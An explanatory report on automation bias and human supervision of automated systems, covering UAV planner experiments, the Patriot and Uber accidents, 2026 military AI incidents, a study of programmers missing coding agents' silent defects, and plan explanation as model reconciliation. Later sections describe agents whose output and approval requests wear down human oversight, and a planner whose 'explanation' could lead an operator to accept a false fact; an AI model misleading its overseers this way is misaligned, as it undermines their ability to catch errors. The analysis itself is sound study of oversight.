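*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the full report on the experiment, ranks the table and exception groups joint worst for these errors. It reports no significant effect of automation level (p = 0.878). If seven errors fell at random among four equal groups, any given group would receive three or more about 24% of the time. Yet the report's executive summary mentions the higher number of wrong targets only for the exception group.

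Most of the errors also occurred when everyone was busiest, so the counts cannot separate automation bias from overload.

Cummings and Mitchell also wrote that the exception group made these errors despite having the best understanding of the current situation. They said the awareness scores came from the chat-window questions, but Mitchell and colleagues reported that the answers disagreed with observers' ratings, so the researchers discarded the answers and used the ratings. The ratings of current understanding depended on how many hits aircraft took in threat areas and how long they waited at targets without the operator noticing. Aircraft that fire automatically spend less time waiting, so the exception group may have earned a high rating without understanding the situation any better.

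### An aid that gave operators more to do

The recommendation group scored lowest in the busier mission. Cummings and Mitchell describe its scores as statistically lower than those of all the other groups, but Mitchell and colleagues report a significant difference only from the exception group (p = 0.032). The recommendations may have lowered performance relative to the table group, the manual baseline here, but the experiment did not establish that they did.

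The likely cause was a button for requesting a later strike time. Headquarters almost always approved requests made 15 minutes ahead and never approved those made just before the deadline. The recommendation group tended to use the button more than the other groups did. Some operators became fixed on one delay and kept asking for it until the last moment, when they should have given up on the target. A granted delay often upset the timing of later strikes. The computer's suggestions had the same flaw, since each relieved one busy period but could create another later.

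The highlighting made this worse by drawing attention to the distant future. Busy periods predicted for the next five minutes were likely to happen, but those 10 to 15 minutes away were much less likely. Under pressure, operators treated them all as equally likely and tried to perfect the whole schedule, neglecting aircraft that needed immediate attention. The table group, who could not easily see distant clashes, moved only the deadlines they were about to miss and scored about average.

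The operators were busy with the schedule, and the aid seems to have hurt them by adding work and directing it to the wrong place. This can happen without blind trust, so counting how often people accept wrong advice would not detect it.

The result also conflicted with a 2002 study by Ruff and colleagues, which reported that management by consent had advantages over manual control in supervising up to four unmanned aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell treated their recommendation group as the closest equivalent to management by consent, though its computer only suggested changes and did not carry them out when the operator approved. Two systems at nearly the same level of automation can thus affect operators differently because of what they display.

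### People guiding a planner

Later work at MIT examined what people can add to a planner that works reasonably well. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes an experiment from around 2011 in which participants supervised three unmanned aircraft, one of them armed, and an unmanned boat. The vehicles had to search for moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. Under the decentralised planner, the vehicles divided the tasks among themselves by exchanging bids. The operator decided which tasks to include, could add areas to search, and approved or modified each new plan.

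Nine participants changed about 30% of the plans, while one operator accepted every plan unchanged and never added a search area. The nine searched up to 30% more area and found up to 50% more targets than that operator, but they were no better at keeping track of targets or destroying hostile ones.

The division makes sense given how the planner worked. It looked only four waypoints ahead when planning a search, so it could neglect a promising area further away, where a person looking at the whole map could send a vehicle. Tracking required rapid calculations of where vehicles and targets would be, which the planner already did well. Once an operator had marked a target as hostile, an armed aircraft followed it by simple rules until it received permission to fire, which left little for a person to improve.

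These gains come from only nine of the experiment's 31 participants, the ones who consistently followed the instruction to look at new plans when the planner prompted them. They also performed better than the other 22. The 50% therefore describes what cooperative, capable operators can add, and an average operator may add much less. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found that operators who refused to work with the planner could lower the system's performance and increase their own workload.

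The planner prompted operators to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Among the nine operators, prompts every 30 seconds led to less area searched and fewer targets found than prompts every 120 seconds. Prompts every 45 seconds did about as well as those every 120 seconds. These differences are tentative because the interval had no significant effect in the overall statistical tests.

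The nine were busy for 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance can drop, so overload is not an obvious explanation for them. The planner itself may have caused part of the effect, because longer intervals gave vehicles more spare time, which they used to search. The area searched also rose with longer intervals for the operator who accepted everything.

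Cummings and colleagues showed that people can improve a plan by contributing knowledge that the planner lacks. Noticing that a plan is wrong is a different skill, and the experiment included no deliberately wrong plans for operators to catch.

Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, built a computer model of how operators' trust in this kind of planner, their workload and their performance affect one another over time, then tested its predictions on people. Frequent players of computer games tended to trust the planner too much. Gamers he primed to start with lower trust performed 10% better than those he primed to start with higher trust. Because both groups were primed, the lower trust may have helped, the higher trust may have hurt, or both.

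The nine cooperative operators in the earlier experiment also played more video games than average. A designer who selects operators for their willingness to work with a planner may therefore also select people who tend to trust it too much. However, Clare's 10% figure measures the performance of the whole system, not how many wrong plans each group accepted.

### Small samples, students and short sessions

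Three people per group can be enough to detect a large effect on something that happens throughout a mission. Mitchell and colleagues found, for example, that the level of automation affected how long aircraft waited while operators dealt with them (p = 0.003). Detecting a difference in rare errors takes far more data. Suppose that operators strike 10% of cancelled targets at one level of automation and 20% at another. An experiment would need about 200 independent opportunities for error in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each group in the busier four-aircraft mission had about nine. The lack of a significant difference is therefore no evidence that the level of automation doesn't affect these errors.

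The 1999 experiment is much stronger in this respect, because with about 40 people in each condition, a difference between 41% and 3% is too large to blame on chance. It is harder to know how far those percentages apply to working operators, since the students had practised for only ten minutes and had little to lose by pressing the wrong button. The simulated engine fire suggests that pilots also make such errors, but it cannot show that they make them at the same rate.

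The failures were also far more frequent than anyone would tolerate in service. The aid in the 1999 experiment failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, or once every five and a half minutes. Participants who noticed a failure had a recent reason to check the aid, so the experiment may underestimate how often people miss a failure after months without one. Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection suffered after only 20 minutes, but half-hour sessions are too short to show how far it eventually declines.

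The newer experiments by Beck and colleagues and by Rosbach and colleagues had better samples than earlier ones, but their participants judged one table or image at a time and had nothing else to watch. A supervisor of four aircraft has to notice that a plan has gone wrong while attending to something else.

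## Does over-reliance cause failures outside the laboratory?

Skitka could compare people who had an automated aid with people who had none. An accident investigator has no such comparison, and must infer over-reliance from logs, recordings and interviews. A case shows over-reliance only if it meets four conditions:

1. The machine's output was wrong.
2. Evidence against it was available to the operator.
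3. The operator had time to use that evidence.
4. The operator did not use it.

A case fails the second condition if the evidence was in a database the operator couldn't open, and the third if the evidence took an hour to check and the operator had only a minute. A case that meets all four conditions may still have other causes, such as a design or staffing decision that made the lapse likely.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

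US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members of a Royal Air Force Tornado on 22 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April (FlightGlobal, 2004). Between those dates, a Patriot radar targeted a US F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* gives the clearest account of the Tornado's loss. According to the report, the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time (still 22 March in Britain) when a Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's computer recognised such missiles partly by their flight profile and partly by their failure to answer a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado's descent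 towards the airfield fitted the profile, and its IFF equipment did not answer, probably because of a power failure that the aircrew could not see.

MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. So the battery's crew had a display that indicated an incoming missile and about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defence.

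Ivor Caplin, the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that the misidentification was the immediate cause but that he could point to no single cause behind it (Caplin, 2004). The inquiry criticised the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and not just those Iraq was likely to have. It also criticised the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the crew's training, which had not prepared them to spot false alarms. The battery lacked its communications equipment, so it was operating in what FlightGlobal calls autonomous mode. This means that the crew were working without the wider air picture from headquarters, not that the battery fired by itself.

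The crew acted on a computer classification that was clearly wrong, but it is less clear that they had evidence against it. They had poor access to information held elsewhere about friendly flights. They could have waited, and the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

The crew did have one reason for doubt. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that earlier tests in the region had positively identified too few aircraft. A missing answer is weaker evidence of a missile when friendly aircraft often fail to answer. Suppose that tracks with the Tornado's profile are 20 times as likely to be friendly aircraft as missiles, and that missiles never answer. If 1% of friendly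 aircraft fail to answer, the odds are 5 to 1 that a silent track is a missile. If 20% fail to answer, the screen would look the same, but the odds would be 4 to 1 that the track is a friendly aircraft.

US investigators put more emphasis on the crews' dependence on the automation. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, observed that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software. According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with that from other sensors. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, went further in *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. He called the crews' trust in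 the automation uncritical and blamed much of it on inadequate training.

The Tornado case therefore shows a commission error but only partly meets the test for over-reliance. If the Army trained its crews to trust the software and deployed them without the means to check it, their trust came from policy at least as much as from their own bias.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Behind the wheel was a single operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over when necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in its 2019 report.

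| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| Next 4 seconds or so | The system keeps changing its classification, discards her earlier positions each time, and so fails to predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognises an imminent collision but delays braking for one second, a feature meant to prevent reactions to false alarms |
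| 0.2 seconds | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator had been glancing down at her phone throughout the trip, and looked up about a second before the impact. Nothing inside the car had warned her that the system was having trouble classifying an object ahead, so she needed to be watching the road, as she was supposed to, to notice the hazard. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision.

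This case meets all four conditions, and the operator made an omission error. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

The board also blamed Uber. The company had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving. It rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing its operators. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was. The board attributed the weak supervision of operators to an inadequate safety culture, and criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of the testing.

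A second operator might not have noticed Herzberg either, since pairs in Skitka's study caught no more errors than people working alone. But someone in the passenger seat would almost certainly have noticed the first operator's phone.

It is harder to establish whether the automation caused the distraction. People also look at phones while driving ordinary cars, and nobody knows what this operator would have done if she had been steering. Watching the road doesn't guarantee a response either. In a test-track experiment with Volvo cars, some drivers hit an obstacle while looking straight at it. The board's explanation fits the laboratory evidence on complacency, but the collision alone isn't enough to confirm it.

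### A false report about a Chinese ship

Military cases from 2026 involve newer software, but the public evidence about them is much weaker. That spring, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

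According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's account, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The analyst had entered information about the ship's manifest, and the system had combined open sources with classified signals intelligence. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report.

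The account depends on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). The public does not know which chatbot the analyst used, what the analyst asked it, or whether its answer expressed any doubt. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the command's Pacific branch responded to its questions.

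Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that nobody has explained exactly how the analyst reached the conclusion or how the error came to light. Without those details, only the first condition of the test is reasonably well supported. The manifest may have plainly contradicted the chatbot or been too vague for anyone to tell whether it did.

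The officers who received the report may not have known that a chatbot had helped to write it. If so, they were relying on a colleague and a familiar format rather than on the chatbot. They eventually checked the report, so they do not meet the last condition. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, offered a rival explanation in her interview with Keating. She said that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI, and that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

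### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, US missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children (Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*).

The school had once shared a compound with a military base, but satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate school entrance. In March, the New York Times reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible for the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform, citing reports that the targeting data was out of date. An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019, but according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*,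 the analyst's note went into a system that was not connected to the main database for choosing targets.

US forces also used Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven merges information from radar, drones, satellites and other sources, identifies the best-placed unit to strike a target, and generates courses of action. Because Maven partly automates planning, the central question is whether people accepted its output when they should have questioned it.

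Anonymous sources have given two different answers. In July, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed alerts about old intelligence, but that commanders in a hurry ignored them (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). On this account, people disregarded a machine's warning, which is the reverse of automation bias.

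Bloomberg's sources, describing an internal Pentagon review in September, said some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. That would be an omission error, with staff taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays this account, along with Palantir's reply that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed a fault in its software.

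Both accounts could be true, since commanders may have dismissed alerts in one system while their staff expected another system to raise them. Neither account shows that Maven malfunctioned. It appears to have passed on a false record, so the first condition is met only if a target built on bad data counts as "the machine's output".

Plenty of evidence showed that the site had become a school, but it is uncertain how much of it the people approving the target could see. The analyst's note never reached the database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. They also had little time. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped staff condense hours of preparation into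 minutes.

Understaffing is another competing explanation. CNN reported that the US Central Command team responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and Bloomberg's sources said that no member of such a team had reviewed the site. A fully staffed team might have caught the error regardless of what anyone believed about Maven.

Semafor's sources blamed humans rather than AI, but over-reliance on AI is itself a human error, so their account doesn't rule it out. The better-supported explanation is that old data passed through a rushed, understaffed process. The claim about Maven may prove correct, but it depends on anonymous descriptions of a review that the Pentagon had not released. According to an official cited by KEYT, investigators had submitted findings in April, and the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years.

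After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One of Bloomberg's sources said these had already found anomalies. The checks may prevent some mistakes, but they also give staff more reason to assume that an unflagged target is sound, which would make any error the checks miss harder to catch.

### Programmers and coding agents

Programmers increasingly work as supervisors too. An AI coding agent takes a goal, plans the changes, edits the files and tests the result, while the programmer decides whether to accept it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several described checking only whether the finished program seemed to work, and one said that repeated success was a reason to stop examining the output.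 Others knowingly checked less on unimportant tasks and considered this sensible.

The researchers then gave six short programming tasks to 36 people with at least basic Python skills. Each participant received two correct programs from the agent, two with a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two with a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the requirements and the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and edit the program. The design therefore meets the first two conditions of the test, and participants could keep working until they were satisfied.

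They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of those who failed had done some checking. One task, for example, required a program to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, and testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it at all. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The 43 failures break down as follows:

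| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory automatic checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

Only six failures came from participants doing no extra checking. Most participants made the effort to check (*c* in the checking rule), but the checks they chose had little chance (*d*) of finding the error. In the last four failures, the participants knew that the program was wrong, so those failures were not over-reliance.

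Whether the remaining 39 involved over-reliance depends on what counts as reasonable effort. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. A beginner who cannot follow the code may have no practical way to find some defects, even with the whole program on the screen. Success rates also varied by task, from 8% to 75%.

Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation that a noticed failure restores attention and later success erodes it. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects that came before a visible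 failure (39%) and after one (40%).

Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks as often as before, but the checks were better aimed and they recognised defects more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because everyone received the feedback before the second round.

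The study also had no comparison group that worked without the agent. Some participants might have misunderstood the refund rule even if they had written the program themselves, so the 61% failure rate does not measure the harm done by the agent. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said this was why they had made less effort. The experiment does show that people can miss an agent's mistakes while actively checking its work.

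### Does agent design make supervision worse?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents damage the abilities their supervisors need. An agent produces plans, tool commands and reports faster than anyone can read them. It also interrupts the user with requests for approval, and people who receive many of these tend to stop reading them. The user gets less practice at the underlying work and so becomes worse at judging it. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach future agents to behave in ways that careful supervisors would have rejected.

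These claims have different levels of support. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence on declining skills comes from earlier research on automation and from studies of people using AI systems, many of them chatbots rather than agents. Its evidence on approval fatigue includes programmers' own accounts. It also cites a more directly relevant study of experienced developers using coding agents. They tended to treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. Dissanayake and colleagues found the same assumption about tests among some of their participants.

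None of this shows the paper's central claim, that months of supervising agents make a person worse at supervising them. Showing it would require testing the same people repeatedly and comparing them with others who kept doing the work by hand. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. But a sample of 36 could easily miss a moderate effect, and experienced users may differ from others in ways that hide it.

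Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that developers add deliberate pauses and displays that help users regain their understanding of the situation, and that employers rotate supervisors and preserve their skills. Their position is plausible given Bainbridge's observations about plant operators and the known effects of automation on monitoring. Evidence of the problem does not establish whether these remedies would work for agents, or whether the benefits would justify the time they take.

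### Why cases do not give a rate

One well-documented accident is enough to show that over-reliance can lead to failure outside the laboratory. In Tempe, the operator of a system that usually drove acceptably had stopped watching, and neither the operator nor the system responded to a pedestrian in time. But investigators study such cases only after something has gone wrong, so their reports leave out most of the times an operator caught the machine's error.

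Suppose a planner in one control room makes 1,000 wrong proposals in a year and the operators accept 5% of them. In another control room, the planner makes 100 wrong proposals and the operators accept 50%. Each room has 50 failures, and their accident reports could look identical, even though operators in the second room are ten times as likely to accept a wrong proposal.

The Defense Science Board pointed out that dozens of Patriot batteries and some 41,000 allied sorties created possibly millions of occasions for a Patriot to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could be fatal. Two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among so many observations suggest that the whole system seldom failed in this way, but they do not show how often a crew saw a wrong classification and rejected it.

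Publicity distorts the sample further. The false report about the Chinese ship became news because aircraft were already in the air when someone questioned it. An analyst who notices a chatbot's mistake before sending the report creates no incident to investigate. Hindsight also affects how people judge the cases that become known, because evidence against the machine looks more obvious to someone who already knows the machine was wrong.

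Estimating the rate requires counting the errors that operators catch as well as those they miss. Dissanayake and colleagues could do this because they had planted the defects. Some airports do something similar during real work by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags and recording whether screeners notice them.

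## What does it mean to share a mental model with a machine?

An operator and an automated planner often work from different information. The operator may have seen in the chat window that headquarters has cancelled a target still on the planner's list, or the planner may have fault data that the operator has not seen. A shared mental model should make such differences rarer, or at least easier to notice. Psychologists developed the idea for teams of people, so applying it to a planner requires deciding what has to match and what in a machine counts as a model.

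### Four models in a human team

In 1993, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that people work better together when they have similar models of the job and of one another, because each can then predict what the others will need and do. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research that followed and describes the four models that each team member may have. The examples below apply these models to the four-aircraft mission, with the planner as the operator's partner.

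| Model | What it covers | Example from the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The technical systems and how they work | An aircraft circles at its target if no command arrives |
| Task | The procedures, possible outcomes and how to handle them | Headquarters can cancel a target through the chat window |
| Team interaction | Roles, and how and when members communicate | The planner proposes a strike and the operator has 30 seconds to veto it |
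| Teammates | Each member's abilities, habits and beliefs | The planner takes no account of chat messages |

Later researchers often reduce the four to a task model and a team model.

Shared mental models matter most when there is no time to talk. Lim and Klein (2006) explain that team members facing urgent or unfamiliar demands must rely on what they already know to predict one another's actions.

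### Compatible expectations

Two parties can share a mental model without having identical knowledge. A pilot and an air traffic controller know very different things, but they can work together because each knows what the other will do after a given instruction.

*Shared mental models* (Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen, 2011) offers a definition that applies to both people and machines. As Andrews and colleagues describe it, two models are shared to the extent that they produce the same answers to questions about the task and the team. The operator doesn't need to know how the planner searches for a schedule, but both need the same answer about what happens if the operator does nothing for 30 seconds. An operator who thinks the system works by consent (acting only if approved), when it works by exception (acting unless vetoed), may try to hold a strike by not responding, and the strike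 will go ahead.

Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, argue that the circumstances determine which parts of a team's model are most relevant to its performance. *Shared mental models and task decomposition* (2022) adds that when a team can split a task into parts, its members don't all need similar models, and unnecessary overlap may overload them with information. For example, an operator who tried to follow every calculation behind a schedule would have no time to supervise the aircraft.

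### Similarity and accuracy

*Similarity* is how far two models agree, and *accuracy* is how far a model matches the facts. Similarity is enough for a convention. Andrews and colleagues give the example of passing on the right in a hallway, which works because everyone does it, though passing on the left would work just as well. Whether a missile site covers a corridor is a question of fact, and agreeing on the wrong answer can lead to the loss of an aircraft. Nancy Cooke, who developed many of the measures of team knowledge, warned in 2000 that a whole team can think alike and be wrong.

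Suppose a mission depends on ten yes-or-no facts, and the planner's data are right about eight of them. Three operators each have their own beliefs about the ten.

| Operator | Agrees with the planner | Is right | Planner's errors the operator could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 2 |
| C | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 2 |

Operator A's model is the most similar to the planner's, and A can catch neither of the planner's errors. Operator C is no more accurate than A, but C is wrong about different facts from the planner, so C could catch both errors. C might also reject two good proposals. How well an operator can check a planner therefore depends on whether they make the same mistakes, which cannot be determined from the accuracy of either one alone.

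Jonker and colleagues left accuracy out of their definition because it can be measured without comparing teammates. Andrews and colleagues see good reasons to measure both accuracy and the similarity between teammates' models. They also point out that much of a machine's behaviour is fixed, so there is a correct set of expectations that the person has to learn.

An operator can have an accurate mental model of a planner whose information about the world is wrong. An operator who knows that the planner doesn't take chat messages into account can predict that it will propose a strike on a target that was cancelled over chat, and can be ready to veto it. The planner still lists the target as valid, but this does no harm because the operator expects it. The operator needs to predict what the planner will do in order to coordinate with it, and also needs facts from other sources to catch its errors.

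### What counts as the machine's model?

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people's mental models, a machine's representations, and whether the resulting actions fit together. In the paper, saying that an AI agent "understands" something means only that it maintains certain representations and acts in certain ways. In this sense, a person can share a model with a planner without assuming that the planner has a mind.

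Some designers give the machine an explicit store of facts about the team. In 2017, Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams proposed a detailed framework of this kind for robots. According to Lindley and colleagues, it represents goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs explicitly, so that people can check them. Andrews and colleagues add that it estimates people's workload, partly from their heart rate, to anticipate who will need support.

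In the four-aircraft mission, a store like this might contain the following entries:

- Target 3 is on the strike list.
- The operator believes that headquarters has cancelled target 3.
- The operator is responsible for approving strikes.
- The operator's workload is high.

The first two entries conflict, and a rule could make the system prompt the operator about target 3 before scheduling the strike. A planner that stored only the strike list would have nothing to compare the list with.

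Andrews and colleagues object that Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams treat a shared model as something that one teammate can possess. The machine's record of what the operator believes is only an estimate, and the framework cannot compare it with the operator's actual beliefs. The estimate may be wrong if, for example, the operator never read a message. In 2020, Gervits and colleagues implemented the framework and tested it in a virtual task in which people worked with several robots. They did not measure the people's models, so the models they described as shared were shared only among the robots.

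Most automated planners don't store a separate model of the task, so their model is whatever their map, constraints and objective imply. If the objective includes no penalty for flying over a town, the planner treats the town as open country, whether or not anyone intended that.

A machine's model is harder to identify when it has learned a *policy* (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) by trial and error. Andrews and colleagues accept that a policy can reasonably count as a task model, or as a key part of one. But nobody wrote the policy down in terms a person can read, and explaining what a deep learning system does is still largely unsolved. An operator may notice that an aircraft always avoids a certain valley but be unable to tell whether the policy reflects a danger there or a lack of training flights through it.

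A task model of either kind contains no information about the operator. Andrews and colleagues found that AI systems built for a specific task generally make no inferences about the people using them. One way to add a team model is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the goals that best explain a person's choices. A planner could apply it to an operator's past decisions to predict which proposals the operator will change. A claim that a person and a machine share a model may therefore mean that the person can predict the machine, that the machine can predict the person, or both.

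### Explaining a plan by changing the operator's model

Planning researchers have defined one kind of sharing mathematically and call it *model reconciliation*. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a machine that finds the lowest-cost plan in its own model and a person who judges that plan using a different model. Each model consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions, with each action's requirements, effects and cost.

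Write $M^R$ for the machine's model and $M^H$ for the human's. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and $C^*_M$ the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The machine's plan $\pi^*$ needs explaining when

$$C(\pi^*, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi^*, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}$$

The plan is optimal in the machine's model, but another plan looks better to the person. An explanation is a set of changes to the person's model. It is complete if the machine's plan is optimal in the changed model, and the smallest complete set is the *minimally complete explanation*.

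Suppose an aircraft can fly to its target directly through a corridor, at a cost of 10, or take a detour that costs 14. The corridor is closed, but only the planner's model includes the closure. The planner proposes the detour, which seems to the operator to cost 4 more than necessary. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses this difference in cost to measure how hard a plan is for a person to make sense of. The minimally complete explanation is a single fact, that the corridor is closed. Once the operator knows this, the detour is the best plan in both models.

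The planner's model may differ from the operator's in other ways, such as whether a camera on another aircraft is faulty. A list of every difference would also be complete, but the operator would have to find the relevant fact in it. Chakraborti and colleagues also considered listing only the differences that affect actions in the proposed plan. That would fail here because the proposed plan doesn't use the closed corridor, so the list would omit the closure.

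Learning more of the planner's model can also invalidate the smallest explanation. Suppose both models give a northern route a score of 16, where lower is better. The operator expects a headwind there. The planner's data show that the wind has dropped, which lowers the score by 3, and that a new no-fly zone raises it by 3. Once the operator learns of the closure, the detour looks best. If the operator then learns from a weather report that the wind has dropped, the northern route's score seems to be only 13, and the detour looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if learning more of the planner's model can never invalidate it. Here a monotonic explanation would have to include the no-fly zone as well as the closure.

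These explanations are easier to compute than to use because they rest on two assumptions. They assume that the planner has the person's model, which in practice it would have to estimate. They also assume that the person can find the best plan in a model as well as the planner can. An operator cannot compare millions of possible schedules, so even after a complete explanation, the operator may have to trust that the planner's schedule is the best.

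The machine can avoid having to explain its plan by choosing one the person already expects, if that plan is feasible. If the operator expects a route that uses 15 units of fuel and the best route uses 14, flying the expected one wastes 1 unit but needs no explanation. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) describes a way to find the best compromise between changing the plan and explaining it.

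### When the planner is the one that is wrong

In the reverse case, the corridor is open and the planner proposes the direct route at a cost of 10. But a commander has reported in the chat window that a new missile battery covers the corridor, and nobody has entered this into the planner. The direct route's cost is 30 once the risk of losing the aircraft is included.

In the method of Chakraborti and colleagues, every change must bring the person's model closer to the machine's. The minimally complete explanation is therefore that no missile battery covers the corridor. If the operator accepts this, the direct route becomes the best plan in the operator's model too. That makes the explanation complete by definition, even though the battery exists and the aircraft flies into its range.

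| | Operator lacks a fact | Planner lacks a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's costs (direct, detour) | impossible, 14 | 10, 14 |
| Operator's costs (direct, detour) | 10, 14 | 30, 14 |
| Planner's proposal | Detour | Direct route |
| Smallest complete explanation | The corridor is closed | No battery covers the corridor |
| True cost if the operator accepts | 14 | 30 |
| True cost of the best plan | 14 | 14 |

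The two cases are mathematically alike because the definition does not depend on which model is true. In both, changing one fact in the operator's model makes a plan that looked suboptimal to the operator look optimal.

One-way explanation makes sense when the machine has better information. In an experimental follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a robot worked in a changing environment that its human supervisor could not fully see. The operator of the four aircraft also has less information than the planner in some respects, but has the chat window and knows the mission's purpose.

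A false explanation could help a careful operator. If the planner's display states that no battery covers the corridor, an operator who has just read about the battery learns what the planner's data are missing. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) notes that explaining a plan may lead to an error report if someone finds the robot's model incorrect. Chakraborti and colleagues also allow for the person to negotiate and perhaps have the robot's model changed, although their algorithms compute changes only to the person's model. But an operator who trusts the planner may take the same statement to mean that the battery has gone.

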